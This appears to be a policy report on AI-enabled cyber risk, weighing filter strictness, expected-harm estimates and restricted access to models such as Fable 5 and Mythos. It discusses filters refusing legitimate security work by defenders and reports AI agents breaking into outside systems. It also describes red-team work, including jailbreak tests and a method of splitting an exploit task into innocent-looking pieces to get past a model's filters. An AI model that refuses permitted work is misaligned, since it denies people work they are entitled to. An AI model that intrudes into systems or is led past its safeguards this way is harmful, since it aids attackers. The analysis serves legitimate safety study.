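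The written tests are evidently a poor guide to what a developer will do, since the company without a cyber threshold in its main policy withheld a model, while the company with a Critical threshold released a Critical model to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words nobody can measure, such as "severe". Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but OpenAI's terms "many" and "hardened" leave just as much room for judgement.

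These tests also concern infrastructure more than general misuse. OpenAI's High level comes closest to covering ordinary crime, since a ransomware gang would benefit from automated attacks on reasonably protected companies. The Critical level concerns the kind of well-protected systems that infrastructure depends on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes cyber risk in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems. A model that only made phishing emails more convincing would be unlikely to cross any of these thresholds, no matter how many people lost money.

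### Missed attacks and blocked defenders

The main difficulty with filters is that the same security request can serve attack or defence. When a bank hires a tester to break into its network, the tester asks a model for roughly what a thief would.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories its filters use. The filters block ransomware, spyware and attempts to manipulate physical processes such as power and water for all users. They also block high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as writing exploits or testing the security of industrial control equipment and payment networks, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. They often allow lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and are meant to allow patching and debugging.

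Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A wider margin can block many more defenders to stop a few more attackers. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sessions that involve security work, 100 belong to attackers and 9,900 to defenders. A strict filter catches 99 of the attacker sessions and wrongly blocks 10% of the defender sessions, or 990. A looser filter catches 90 attacker sessions and wrongly blocks 2% of the defender sessions, or 198. The strict filter stops nine more attacker sessions and blocks 792 more defender sessions.

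That probably isn't a good trade if the nine attackers wanted to deface shop websites, but it may be if one of them could have shut down a water supply. This is a reason to filter most strictly where infrastructure is at stake, as Anthropic does. But an engineer who wants to test the controllers in a water company's own pumps can't use Fable 5 for the job and needs trusted access. Stricter filters therefore make infrastructure defenders depend more on identity checks and on the developer approving their access promptly.

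Filters help much less against fraud. Anthropic's cyber filters exclude scams that involve no malicious software, though separate classifiers block some of them. A fraudulent email can look like an ordinary business letter, and a scammer doesn't need the restricted version of a model to write one.

Developers have published some error rates, mostly for how often attacks succeed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests were deliberate attempts to fool the model, and OpenAI has further filters in addition to the model's own refusals. For Fable 5.1, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

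The figures for blocked defenders are less informative. Anthropic's "fewer than 5% of sessions" combines correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it could stay low even if the filters often interrupted security researchers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less purely defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model in cyber tests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security, but its announcement gave no rate.

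Attackers can also split a task into pieces that each look innocent. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers hid the target and the overall aim and asked for harmless-looking parts, such as a fix with a test to check it. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the filter let through little that would help an attacker. Giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own would test that prediction.

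## The case for judging by total expected harm

Anthropic's filters are strictest where infrastructure is at stake and do the least against fraud. Some researchers would first check whether that order is right. They think a developer should add up all the harm it expects from a release, counting a dollar lost to a phishing email the same as a dollar lost in a blackout. If millions of small thefts would cost more than one disaster, after accounting for the disaster's low probability, the thefts should weigh more in the decision.

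Supporters like this approach because it makes people state their assumptions. Someone who fears that a model will black out a country has to estimate how many groups would try, how often they would succeed and what the damage would cost. Critics reply that nobody knows those numbers, and that a method that depends on them will give the most weight to the harms that are easiest to count.

### One scale for every harm

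*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains a simple calculation of expected harm from ransomware (attempts × success rate × damage). The calculation assumes 10 gangs that each make 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and do $800,000 of damage with each success. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

They then checked these inputs by calculating what the criminals would earn. An average ransom of $165,000 and a gang of ten gave each member about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible. Ransomware is common enough to allow this kind of check, but anyone estimating the cost of a national blackout has much less to compare it with.

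In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for measuring different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars. Otherwise, a company might accidentally set a much stricter limit for one risk than for another and misspend its safety budget. They also argue for measuring risk in absolute amounts, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By the same reasoning, a small percentage rise in fraud could do more harm than a large percentage rise in attacks on power stations.

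All three work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. They propose that each company set a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. The company would then work out which abilities could push a model past that limit and use them to set its capability thresholds. It would base release decisions mainly on tests of what the model can do.

They would therefore let estimates of harm inform a release decision but not settle it, mainly because the estimates are still unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company would also be tempted to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop a launch. American aviation regulators can require that a failure that prevents safe flight happen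 no more than once in a billion flight hours, but they have good statistics to work from, and AI developers don't.

### What ordinary cybercrime costs

To estimate how much harm a model would add, researchers need to know how much would happen without it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 earlier sources and found that existing estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Many of the headline figures came from security companies, which gain publicity from large numbers. The paper's own estimate, which Anterola and colleagues use, is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

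Businesses account for about $200 billion. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach in the past year, and 16% of those had a bad outcome. Each affected firm's worst incident cost an average of £8,260, or about $730 per business when averaged over all businesses in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents and multiplied it by Britain's 1.4 million businesses. They then scaled it up to include the public sector and, by comparing GDP, the rest of the world.

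Individuals lose roughly another $200 billion, based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults whose answers imply an average loss of $49 a year from six kinds of crime. Bank and card fraud made up $38 of that. The calculation assumes the six crimes are 30% of all cybercrime against individuals, but the paper also gives a share of 14% for 2024, after cryptocurrency and investment scams had grown. Using 14% would more than double the estimate, to about $440 billion.

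The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence, which the researchers assumed to be half of global cybersecurity spending. They left out deaths, lost sales and the loss of public trust, because these are much harder to measure.

The estimate involves so much scaling that it is only good to an order of magnitude. Even so, the low end of the range is ten times the highest estimate Lukosiute and colleagues cite for WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that hit organisations around the world in 2017. They therefore think that safety frameworks that cover only single catastrophes may have a "blind spot". If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, it would add about $100 billion of harm a year, an amount some developers' frameworks have treated as catastrophic. Criminals could cause that increase by running their existing scams more efficiently.

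An extra $100 billion in harm would also be very hard to detect. The uncertainty interval is $900 billion wide, so a developer could not tell from the totals a year later whether its release had done harm. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether the increase was large enough to matter.

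### What Mythos Preview would add

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and how many of those attempts would succeed. The numbers of attempts below come from applying their percentage increases to their baseline.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Added harm a year |
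|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ready-made malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
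| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on well-protected organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale attacks | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

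The total is $67.9 billion a year, which would be an increase of nearly 14% in cybercrime. The first four rows, which cover the crimes that need the least skill, account for $49.65 billion of it.

For critical infrastructure, the baseline is 60 attempts a year. The AI model adds 2% to that, each extra attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and each success does $3 billion of damage. So the added harm is 0.02 × 60 × 0.002 × $3 billion, or about $7 million a year, which is as much as low-skill crime would add in a little over an hour.

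The success rate is so low because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less skilled newcomers into these attacks and that most of them would fail. Disrupting infrastructure takes rare access and long periods of stealth, and they do not think a model at this level would help much with either. In their baseline, existing attackers succeed 10% of the time.

The figures in the next table are not in the paper. They come from changing its inputs for infrastructure and leaving everything else alone.

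| Assumptions about the extra attacks on infrastructure | Extra successes | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| The published inputs | One in about 400 years | $7 million |
| 10% of the extra attempts succeed | One in about 8 years | $360 million |
| 10% succeed, and AI doubles the number of attempts | 6 a year | $18 billion |
| The same, with $10 billion of damage per success | 6 a year | $60 billion |

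Raising the success rate to 10% makes the row 50 times larger, but it is still much smaller than the row for low-skill crime. With 1.2 extra attempts a year and a 10% success rate, each successful attack would have to do about $414 billion of damage to match the $49.65 billion from low-skill crime.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause even $100 billion of damage. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. If damage grew in proportion to time, causing $414 billion of damage would take a blackout of about a month for the same 100 million people.

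Infrastructure attacks account for more expected harm than general misuse only in the last row, where AI leads to six more successful attacks every year and each costs more than three times the published figure. Someone who thinks infrastructure risk should dominate a release decision has to believe assumptions close to these or find a fault in the method.

The calculation may be wrong to count only extra attempts. A capable model might also help the attackers who are already trying, which seems a more likely route to harm than adding many beginners. If it raised the success rate of the existing 60 attempts from 10% to 11%, it would add $1.8 billion a year, about 250 times the published figure for infrastructure. But existing fraudsters would benefit too. If their success rates rose to those in the first table, low-skill crime would add another $66.5 billion. The correction therefore increases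 both estimates, and the one for low-skill crime is still larger.

### Fitted numbers and missing defences

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their figures. They chose the baseline inputs to make the ten rows total $500 billion, so the large share for low-skill crime reflects their choice of inputs and is not a finding. Some of the results look odd. With 60 attempts a year and a 10% success rate, the baseline has six successful attacks on infrastructure every year, each causing $3 billion in harm. Recorded cyberattacks on power grids come nowhere near this, although infrastructure also includes hospitals and transport.

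The fitting matters less for the comparison with infrastructure than one might expect. If the infrastructure baseline were five times as large, at $90 billion a year, the same assumptions about AI would add only $36 million. The infrastructure row is small because of two guesses, that AI adds 2% more attempts and that 0.2% of them succeed. Better crime statistics would not test either guess.

The 60% success rate against large firms is also uncertain. It comes from a cyber range, a simulated network for safely testing attack skills, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. But when Anterola and colleagues multiplied together estimates for each stage of a real attack, they got 8.4%. They did not resolve the difference. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated harm to large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

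The low-skill figures are the same for weaker AI models, which is a more serious problem for release decisions. Anterola and colleagues put the total at $55.9 billion for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts. For a model that never completed it, the total is still $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and simple ransomware.

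So the $49.65 billion is an estimate of the harm AI adds compared with a world without AI, and withholding Mythos Preview would not prevent that harm if criminals could use a weaker model for the same scams. The marginal risk of going from GPT-5.5's level to Mythos Preview's is $12 billion a year, all of it from attacks on large firms. Mythos Preview might well make fraud more profitable than GPT-5.5 does, but we can't tell from this calculation by how much.

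The calculation also assumes no benefits to defenders. A model that can write exploits can help find and fix the flaws behind them, and email providers already use AI to catch phishing. To test this assumption, Anterola and colleagues recalculated the total with better defences cancelling some or all of the low-skill harm. The total falls to $43.1 billion if they cancel half of that harm and $18.25 billion if they cancel all of it, with nearly all of the remainder coming from attacks on large firms.

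Judging by total expected harm still leaves out a model's benefits, which Lukosiute and colleagues think could outweigh the harm. They also warn that the benefits would probably be uneven, since large companies in rich countries do most of the security spending. If a bank's defences improve and criminals turn to clinics and small town councils, total harm could rise even though defenders as a whole have better tools.

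Judging a release by its total effect would require counting these benefits, along with the model's value to people who have nothing to do with security. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators faced a similar problem. The regulators estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery is not captured in the developer's revenue.

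### When a crime becomes a disaster

Listing ransomware and infrastructure attacks in separate rows hides the overlap between them, because a gang's ordinary ransomware may hit a hospital. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that ransomware has stopped health services and fuel pipelines, and that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals used it against its government.

In the published figures, AI adds 5,000 ransomware attacks on large firms, and 3,000 of them succeed. If one success in a thousand also caused a $3 billion infrastructure failure, there would be three failures and $9 billion of damage a year, more than 1,000 times the figure in the row for deliberate attacks on infrastructure. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, but it shows that this row could be accurate and still leave out most of the danger to infrastructure.

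Worms are another way this could happen. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroy or lock data on every machine they reach. Its researchers think the main obstacle for attackers is finding an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, needs no click from the victim and gives the attacker extensive remote control. If AI removed that obstacle, one group could hit shops, hospitals and power companies in the same week.

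Supporters of judging by expected harm can still keep their method. Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the separate rows with a tree that follows each attack through its possible consequences. The tree would need many more estimates, and nobody has good data for most of them. It would probably also strengthen one of the supporters' arguments, since making ordinary ransomware harder would then also count as protecting hospitals and pipelines.

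### Deaths and the weight of catastrophe

The $500 billion baseline leaves out deaths, which seems to understate infrastructure risk relative to fraud. A supporter of expected harm would put a dollar value on each life and include it. Suppose the value is $10 million, and each successful attack on infrastructure kills 1,000 people. The damage per success rises from $3 billion to $13 billion, but at the published success rate, the expected harm from infrastructure attacks is still only about $31 million a year. Counting deaths on this scale doesn't change the ranking unless the attacks are also much more likely than Anterola and colleagues assume.

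Some people object to putting a dollar value on deaths, because deaths are irreversible and many thefts are not. A careful calculation would address part of this objection by subtracting any money that victims get back. But fraud does permanent harm too. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that criminals may be holding about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. AI could reduce the demand for these workers by replacing them, or increase it by making each one more profitable. The $500 billion doesn't include the harm to these workers or the distress of the people they defraud.

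Another objection is that a disaster is worse than many small harms that add up to the same damage. A country can absorb a million small thefts, but a long blackout also disables the hospitals, banks and phone networks that people need to recover. Supporters can answer that these effects are more damage, so the estimated harm from each successful attack should be higher. Disasters need extra weight only if they are still worse after the estimate includes all their consequences.

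Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators in other industries set one limit for the risk of a single death and another for the risk of an accident that kills a group of people. The limit for group deaths is not necessarily stricter per expected death, and regulators disagree about where to set it. The yearly chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

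The objection requires giving extra weight to infrastructure damage. With the published figures, a dollar of infrastructure damage would have to count about 7,000 times as much as a dollar of fraud for the two totals to be equal, or about 140 times as much if the success rate were 10%. Very few people would defend the first number, and the second is still extreme.

A better argument for taking catastrophe seriously is that the published inputs may be wrong. Anterola and colleagues used single values and left a full treatment of the uncertainty for later. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that the $7 million figure is right and a 10% chance that the right figure is $60 billion, the last one in the second table. The expected harm is then about $6 billion a year, more than 800 times the published figure, even if disasters get no extra weight.

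That is still much less than the $49.65 billion from low-skill crime. But it is half of the $12 billion difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether to release Mythos Preview. A fairly small doubt about the infrastructure estimate is therefore enough to make infrastructure risk important to the decision again.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero. They say this rule would stand even if someone revised the dollar estimates of harm. They also estimate how the harm would change under each release condition, but they base this on guesses that nobody has audited.

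### General misuse in the decisions of late 2026

In autumn 2026, governments reported a sharp rise in attacks that looked more like general misuse than sabotage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that attacks by people using AI had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used existing methods, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

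Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate in October was roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures count reports rather than losses, and one breach at a company that stores data for others can produce many reports.

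Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models that autumn until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on November 30, writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By then the pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

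Johnson's article treats the pause on releases as part of a six-week delay, but the six weeks apply to the training of Anthropic's next model, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the filters are good enough.

In April, Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview to give defenders time for repairs. In November, the condition for release concerned the company's own filters, which can stop many kinds of misuse whether or not anyone has repaired a power grid. The November condition is closer to what supporters of judging by total expected harm want.

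Severe misuse may have been the main reason for the pause, so we can't conclude that Anthropic now judges releases by adding up all the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that disclosed the pause, Amodei (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse and doesn't mention fraud alongside them. Outsiders can't tell which requests the filters were failing to catch.

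The pause also can't affect all of the attackers. According to the British agency, they were using cheap open models or illegally resold access. Better filters might catch some of the people who bought access to Anthropic's models, but not those using open models.

A developer judging by expected harm should therefore estimate how much harm each restriction would prevent, as well as how much harm each risk causes. Based on the published figures, a filter that stopped 1% of AI-assisted low-skill crime would prevent about $500 million of damage a year, while a perfect defence against the extra attacks on infrastructure would prevent $7 million. But filters are weak against fraud, so a real one may stop less than 1% of this crime.

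## The case against restricting access

Restricting a model can do harm, because some of the people who lose access would have used it to repair their systems. Opponents of restriction think the defenders who lose access often have the weakest security. They also object to a few companies deciding who gets the best protection. Some think ordinary security practices can handle most of the threat, though few opponents want no limits at all.

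### The June suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

Ten days after the order, Matthew Ferren, who used to develop cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argued in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that such restrictions were harming American cyber defence. Like supporters of withholding, he thought defenders had limited time before attackers got capable models, whether by tricking public ones, gaining illicit access to restricted ones or building their own. He therefore wanted as many defenders as possible to have the tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He pointed to open-source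 software and bug bounties, which expose flaws but make everyone's systems more resilient.

Whether a defender loses by waiting depends on who gets the model first. In the earlier example, attackers needed 7 days and firms needed 90, so a firm was exposed for 83 days if both got the model immediately. If both wait 180 days, the exposure starts later but lasts just as long. But if attackers get access on day 60 and the firm still waits until day 180, the firm is exposed from day 67 to day 270, which is 203 days. Ferren's argument is strong in this last case and weak in the others. The case is a realistic worry, since unauthorised users did get into Mythos Preview, though a few intruders are less dangerous than all the criminals who could buy access after a general release.

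Ferren called programmes like Project Glasswing "a strong start". He objected to sudden government orders and to relying on companies that may stop paying for other people's defence once they have shareholders to satisfy. He wanted the government to fund access and to help test open-source projects and industrial control systems, which he thought got too little attention. He also wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. His article is therefore better support for giving more defenders access than for releasing models to everyone.

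Security professionals objected within days of the order. By June 16 nearly 150 had signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories also wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

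These two complaints are in tension, because defenders could switch to other models and lose little if those models are nearly as good, while if Mythos 5 is much better, the suspension also kept something valuable from attackers. The letter makes most sense if a modest difference in quality matters more to defenders, who have to check all their code, than to attackers, who may need only one flaw.

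Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the order could also split security teams, many of which include people who aren't US citizens, and push them towards workarounds that are harder to see. Nobody has measured how many repairs the suspension delayed. The number may be small because the suspension was short, but a year-long restriction would delay more.

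### Refused requests

Fable 5's filters have lasted longer than the suspension. The day after the launch, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, reported complaints from security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said the model refused anything even "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post.

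Anthropic made the filters stricter when Fable 5 came back in July. Katie Moussouris, who set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty, wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the filters now sent routine coding and debugging to a weaker model, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

Moussouris thinks governments have made this mistake before. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that thieves could break. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exporting weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". She recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was broad enough to cover people reporting flaws or responding to attacks. She then spent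 years on the American team that negotiated exemptions for them.

Her examples show how easily a rule meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. But a company can correct a filter much faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. Two months after Fable 5 returned, Fable 5.1 came with a looser rule on source code. That addressed part of the complaint, but it did not help utilities that have only compiled software.

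### Banks outside the programme

Project Glasswing began with one bank, JPMorganChase, and European authorities soon objected. On April 21, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos so that competition would not be distorted (Koranyi, 2026, *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns*). His colleague Michael Theurer said that banks understood the threat but could not test which of their flaws the model would find (The Star, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*).

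By May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems Europe relied on every day, while no European institution could see the findings.

A European bank without access to the model could still install Microsoft's patches on the same day as JPMorganChase. But banks also write their own software, which Microsoft does not check, and the American banks with access had a real advantage in checking theirs.

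Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said of banks without Mythos that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," in an interview quoted in The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*. In July the ECB told banks to fix gaps in their defenses against AI-assisted attacks by October 31. The order included the European units of JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs, according to Pape (2026), *ECB tells banks*. The supervisors evidently thought banks could do a lot of useful work without Mythos.

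Supporters of staged access can reply that the group of users grew. Anthropic's June expansion covered about 15 countries, as CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reported, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually gained access. But ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that it did not get the newer version, 5.1. That delay is as long as the firms in the example above needed for the whole repair.

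Britain's large banks were also waiting for access. In July Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and a government adviser on AI, said the banks had no date for it, while a few institutions, mainly the British branches of American banks, already had it. *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reported this and Anthropic's reply that it was gradually opening the model to institutions outside the United States. Staged access can therefore widen, but the developer decides how fast, and foreign institutions have tended to get access later.

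### What water companies need

Infrastructure operators complained too. In May, people familiar with private discussions described "annoyance" among operational technology companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, was among the organisations that met the White House's cyber office to discuss Mythos and similar threats.

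The operators had good reason to be annoyed. Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several American infrastructure sectors by targeting equipment from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. A utility often can't repair such equipment itself, because the vendor controls the software. If manufacturers can use the best models, they can protect thousands of utilities that don't use AI themselves. This part of the case against restriction is strong, and Anthropic partly conceded it when it extended access to power and water organisations in June.

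It is much harder to show that small utilities themselves lose from restriction. More than 97% of America's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute, and many have hardly any IT or security staff. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) describes systems that have only a few employees and compete with schools, roads and police for funding.

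The support that AWWA, the American water utilities' association, has called for does not require a frontier model. After attacks on water systems in several states that summer, AWWA (2026) said success depended on timely threat intelligence, technical expertise, training and money. In Congress, it supported measures to pay for cybersecurity training, help rural systems and encourage utilities to join WaterISAC, the industry's group for sharing information about threats.

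Some of the weaknesses are also simple. AMWA (2026), which represents large water agencies, testified in February that anyone online could manipulate more than half of the devices linked to water and wastewater systems without logging in. In January 2024, a Russian group claimed to have used such controls to make a water tank overflow in a small Texas town. A model that finds unknown flaws is little use to a utility that lets anyone online control its pumps, or one that can't patch. Even firms that can patch have to choose what to fix first, as Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Nextgov/FCW: "when they get it, where do they start?"

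Small utilities can benefit more when someone else does the work. The Water Watch Center monitors utilities in 26 states for free, according to MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026). A service like that could investigate problems for many small systems at once if it had trusted access. Operators can also use the models they already have. In BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint suggests that they use language models to get rid of drudgery unrelated to finding flaws.

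Restriction does the most harm to people and organizations that can fix the vulnerabilities they find but are too small or poorly connected to get access. An open-source maintainer can turn a report into a patch the same afternoon, and that patch may protect a small water company that runs the software without knowing it.

### Who gets to decide

The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, is more worried about concentrated power. Its paper *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that when safety depends on keeping models away from people who would misuse them, a few companies and officials decide who may use the best tools and which questions the tools will answer, and everyone else has to trust them. The institute accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind, but fears that the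 arrangement will become permanent and that less scrupulous companies will copy it.

The best evidence against restricting access comes from Anthropic's limits on distillation, which have little to do with hacking. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic notified users whenever its filters intervened, except when it suspected distillation. It then degraded the service without telling them. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised on June 11 and made the limit visible. Although Anthropic could argue that a distilled copy might lack Fable 5's safeguards, the filter also protected Anthropic's business from rivals, and users couldn't challenge the limit while they didn't know about it.

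Restricting access can also disrupt businesses that depend on a few suppliers. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, a legal AI company, sued over the June order because its developers in Canada had lost access. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance company IO, asked what it means when "a tool your business depends on can be switched off overnight". A bank that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have faced that situation in June.

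Competition gives customers some protection, since a defender whom one company turns away may get help from another. While Anthropic was still keeping European institutions waiting, OpenAI offered to work with them and with Europe's utilities, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, ENISA was testing OpenAI's Astra as well as Mythos 5. Both companies are American, however, and subject to the same government's orders.

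The Stimson Center also thinks restrictions take money and attention away from repairs. It points to the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure. But Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported a week after Glasswing's launch that the administration had already slashed the agency's budget and staff, so access restrictions can't have caused those cuts. Withholding the model may even have helped repairs get funding. Kaiser noticed that boards and chief executives had started asking about security, and thought this showed companies were taking it more seriously.

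The worry about power is sound even without the claim about money. It is a reason for developers to publish their criteria for access, tell users when a filter has intervened and let people appeal. None of these steps would require giving attackers a dangerous model.

### Ordinary security practice

Some security specialists think the debate exaggerates the danger. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, September 2026) collected several specialists' responses to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, said people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses and open-source maintainers should be strengthening their systems.

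Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, listed familiar controls: monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and looking for unusual behaviour. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would hold on to the machines or evade the police.

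These specialists were mostly discussing AI systems that act on their own, so their arguments apply only partly to decisions about release. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's best models can't escape and run elsewhere because they need what amount to supercomputers. But a criminal could still misuse such a model through an ordinary account. Several of the specialists also criticised the lack of federal oversight or independent review, so they may not support fewer controls.

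But their advice does apply to human attackers, and the water industry's own analysts see the threat similarly. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the model as changing the speed and scale of existing threats, not as "a completely new class of attack". A login screen on a pump's controls stops strangers whether or not they have an AI model. If a utility separates its office network from its control network, an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in the office network still has to find a way into the control network.

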